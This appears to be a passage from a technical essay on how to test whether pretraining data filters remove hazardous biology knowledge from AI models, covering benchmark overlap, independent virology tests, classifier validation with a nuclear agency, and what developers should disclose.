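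The standard error of the difference between two models may be lower still, because all the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of their filters, and these scored between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust questions, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That suggests a standard error of about 1.6 points, although four models are too few to be sure.

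#### What a difference would mean

The pooled accuracy should fall somewhere between the complete filter's 35.4% and the unfiltered model's 43.0%. The middle column below converts it into the share of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The last column combines that share with the complete filter's 58%, supposing that 40% of the hazard lies in topics that WMDP doesn't cover and that the filter treats those topics like the left-out ones:

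| Accuracy on left-out categories | Knowledge left on a topic the filter wasn't built for | Hazardous knowledge left overall |
|---|---|---|
| 35.4%, same as the complete filter | 58% | 58% |
| 39.2%, halfway | 79% | 66% |
| 43.0%, same as no filter | 100% | 75% |

In the top row, the filter works as well on a new topic as on the topics it was built from, so the benchmark score needs no correction. In the bottom row, the filter has no effect on new topics. An error of 2.3 points is small enough to tell these two cases apart, but a result in the middle would fit a wide range of values.

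A good result on a held-out category would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because WMDP's categories are closely related and several concern viruses. A filter built without the virology papers would still contain many virology terms from papers on reverse genetics and viral vectors, so it could do well on virology and still fail on a hazard with a different vocabulary. If it failed on virology despite containing those terms, it would probably do worse on more distant topics. The history of bioweapons is probably a harder test than virology, since documents about it use fewer laboratory terms.

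### Independent tests of hazardous biology

The best-known source of questions for testing a filter on topics outside WMDP is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting in virology and excludes explicitly hazardous material. SecureBio, which designed it, has also made three non-public tests: World Class Bio (WCB), the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT).

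Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on all four for 13 open-weight models, including the company's own model, Beam:

| Test | Release | Format | Expert reference | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only part | July 2026 | 107 questions, select every true statement | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| HPCT | July 2026 | 100 questions, select every true statement | 31% | 61% |
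| MBCT | August 2025 | 200 questions, select every true statement | 33% | 59.3% |
| WCB | February 2026 | 96 questions, free-form answers | 14% | 47.9% |

The full VCT has 279 questions, but 172 require images, leaving 107 that don't. The expert reference for VCT is the experts' average score, 21.1%, while the other three references are scores that beat the typical expert. For HPCT and MBCT, each expert answered only questions in their own field.

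These tests are more independent of WMDP-based filters than WMDP itself because they have a different format and, as far as anyone has reported, their questions did not come from the forget corpus. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* judged VCT substantially more informative than WMDP about real biological risk, partly because VCT targets tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out.

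The tests are only partly independent, though. SecureBio staff helped write WMDP, so the two sets of tests may share assumptions about which biology is dangerous. Like much of WMDP, VCT and HPCT also focus on viruses. MBCT covers routine molecular biology, so it is more useful for measuring unwanted damage than hazardous knowledge.

#### Whether small models can score above chance

These tests may be too difficult for the models in filtering experiments. Nobody appears to have published scores on them for research models of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*. Reflection AI compared Beam, which has about 500 billion parameters, with companies' general-purpose models.

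The scoring rule makes small differences hard to detect. On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Each question has between four and ten statements, so a random selection succeeds between 0.1% and 7% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that VCT could not detect the effect of the blocklist filter in *Deep Ignorance*. On WMDP's robust questions, the unfiltered model's score corresponds to knowing about 24% of the answers, and the filtered model's to about 14%. If the models know the same shares of the statements in VCT and guess the rest, and each question has six statements, the unfiltered model would get 5.7% of the questions right and the filtered one 3.4%. With 107 questions, the standard error of that 2.3-point difference is 2.8 points.

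Scoring each statement separately would help. Under the same assumptions, the scores would be 62% and 57%, a difference of 5 points with a standard error of about 2.7. The real difference would probably be smaller, since VCT is harder than WMDP. Filtering research therefore needs an independent test that is easier than VCT, with many more questions, or else a measure based on the probability of each correct answer.

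A low score on a very hard test is no evidence that a filter worked if the unfiltered model scores just as badly. This holds even if, as Epoch AI argued, poor performance on existing biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk.

#### Tests of behaviour and practical ability

Some newer tests involve more than answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) introduced biology tasks for AI agents, which work through several steps and use software tools. Reflection AI ran two of these tasks, each on ten DNA sequences. A model that can search the web may find information the filter removed, so such tasks measure the combined ability of the model and its tools. This combined ability is closer to the real risk, but it shows the effect of filtering less precisely.

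BioTIER, SecureBio's set of 542 prompts, measures whether a model refuses. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts with PhD-level knowledge wrote every prompt by hand. A model that has never learned to refuse could score badly even if it didn't know the answers, because BioTIER counts a wrong answer as a failure to refuse. To test a filter, researchers would have to grade the answers for correctness.

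BioTIER could also create a new overlap between filter and test. SecureBio designed BioTIER's categories to guide data filtering as well as refusals. If a developer built a filter from those categories and then tested it on BioTIER's prompts, the same problem would arise as with WMDP's forget corpus, though the overlap would be in topics rather than documents.

Trials with people depend less on the sources used to build a filter, but they are expensive and noisy. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to work on a hypothetical plan involving a dangerous virus, half using Beam and half using another model, Kimi K3. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person contributed about 85% of the Kimi group's total. A trial of that size couldn't measure a filter's effect.

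#### An outside test of a filtered model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA, and its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports an independent test of whether the model's internal activity contains information about how harmful different influenza viruses are. The researchers fitted a simple linear predictor to a tenth of their examples and tested it on the other 332. Its predictions were 77% better than those from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and the researchers concluded that relevant knowledge had probably survived the filter.

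*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, lists the institutions involved as Scale, Princeton, the University of Maryland, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The team was therefore independent of Evo 2's developers, and its test did not use the filter's own categories.

The comparison with Llama is weak, however, because a model trained on DNA should beat a model trained on text at this task, with or without a filter. The result is good evidence that some useful information remained, but nobody can tell how much the filter removed without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

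### Secrecy and outside validation

The most relevant questions about weapons are often too sensitive to publish, so WMDP tests related knowledge instead. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request it. This keeps the questions out of training data, but it also prevents other scientists from checking whether the answers are right, whether models can guess them, or which hazards are missing. Outsiders could find the guessable questions in WMDP only because it is public.

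The owner of a sealed test could publish the number of questions on each broad topic, the score expected from guessing, the score a model gets when it sees only the answer options, and the results for a few well-known models, without revealing any questions. A second organisation could inspect a random sample of the questions and publish the error rate it finds.

If a developer hosts the model being tested, the sealed questions pass through the developer's computers, and refusals may hide the model's knowledge. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on BioTIER's high-risk prompts rose by almost 30% within three months because Google had added a safeguard outside the model. A test of filtering should therefore run directly on the weights from before any refusal training. For open-weight models, an outside body can download the weights and run the test without showing the developer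 any questions.

#### Anthropic and the nuclear agency

Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to validate a classifier that monitors conversations with Claude. The agency couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. Secrecy poses a similar problem for validating filters for pretraining data.

Agency staff first spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, in a form they were allowed to share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. To test it, the company generated hundreds of prompts from examples the agency had supplied, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results. The agency checked these against the expected labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated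 the process.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%, so roughly three quarters of the prompts were worrying. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the real false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4% even though the classifier flagged none of them.

The agency's expertise makes the labels more credible than a company's own would be. But the test wasn't independent of the classifier, because the agency supplied both the signs used to build the classifier and the examples used to write the test prompts. Each repetition of the cycle made the test less independent. If the agency had overlooked some kind of dangerous conversation, both the classifier and the test would probably have missed it.

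Real use provided a better check than the synthetic prompts. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, a kind of error the synthetic prompts had not revealed. It also caught worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Because the testers wrote these prompts for another purpose, the prompts are closer to a held-out evaluation than the synthetic set is, although Anthropic gave no detection rate for them.

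An agency could adapt this arrangement to pretraining filters by combining a topic split with a sealed test. It would divide its list of hazardous topics at the start, give the developer one part to build the filter, write questions about the other part, and report only a single overall score each for the filtered and unfiltered models.

#### How a test wears out

A test stops being fully independent once its results lead to a change in the filter. SecureBio plans to develop smaller tests for gaps it has found in existing safeguards, so that developers can fix those gaps. This is a sensible way to improve safeguards, but developers will need new questions to show that a fix works beyond the original test.

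Restricting feedback slows this process, as the reusable holdout does, and a test's owner can also keep some questions in reserve. The current tests are too small to hold back many questions. Half of VCT's text-only part is about 53 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

New tests will probably come from a small group of specialists. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will provide the European Commission with evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks over three years. It will adapt VCT and develop new tests for threats that existing ones don't cover. Another member, Nemesys Insights, helped write the scoring rules for Reflection AI's trial. Government funding makes the tests more independent of AI companies, but if the same few experts advise on filters and write the tests, their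 blind spots will affect both.

### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues report that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were among the companies whose 2025 documents mentioned a pretraining filter without giving precise details. Chen and colleagues gave more detail, but they described an experiment at Anthropic rather than the filter used for a released model.

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that methods that limit a model's biological knowledge or abilities are common for language models. The forum made no claims about which combination of safeguards works best, because researchers are still working out how to measure how well safeguards resist attack.

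Reflection AI's report on Beam is a more recent example. The company removed or redacted some kinds of personal data and filtered out "not safe for work" content. It named no weapons topics and wrote that future filtering would include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". It published no comparison with an unfiltered model.

The same report describes the biology tests in detail, including how many times the company ran each model on them and how it scored the answers. Beam had the highest HPCT score of the 13 models, at 61%. Readers can learn a good deal about Beam's biology knowledge from the report, but not how filtering affected it.

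Developers of specialised biology models have disclosed more. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Its developers reported that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse for other proteins. Such disclosure is easier for biological sequences because databases already sort them by organism. Developers of language models also need to explain how they decided what was hazardous.

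### What a filtering report should state

Readers need the following facts to judge how far a filter and its test overlap:

- Who defined the hazard, and where the keywords, seed documents and labels came from. The report should name any that came from the benchmark's makers, and any person or model that also helped to write, select or grade the test.
- Whether the people who built the filter had seen the test questions, the papers behind them or scores on individual topics.
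- How many filters and thresholds the developer tried, which test decided between them, and the results for those that lost.
- The share of documents and tokens that the filter removed, by broad topic where this is safe to publish, and what replaced them.
- Recall on a random sample that includes documents the filter let through. If one in 1,000 of these is hazardous, labelling 10,000 would turn up about ten, enough for a rough estimate.
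- Scores for the filtered and unfiltered models on each topic, with the number of questions, the guessing rate and the standard error. The report should also give the number of models trained with each filter.
- Whether the scores come from the model alone or from a system that can refuse questions or search the web.
- Results on at least one test that played no part in building or tuning the filter, with its authors, its topics and the number of times earlier results on it had led to changes. If no such test exists, the report should name the hazardous topics that nobody tested.
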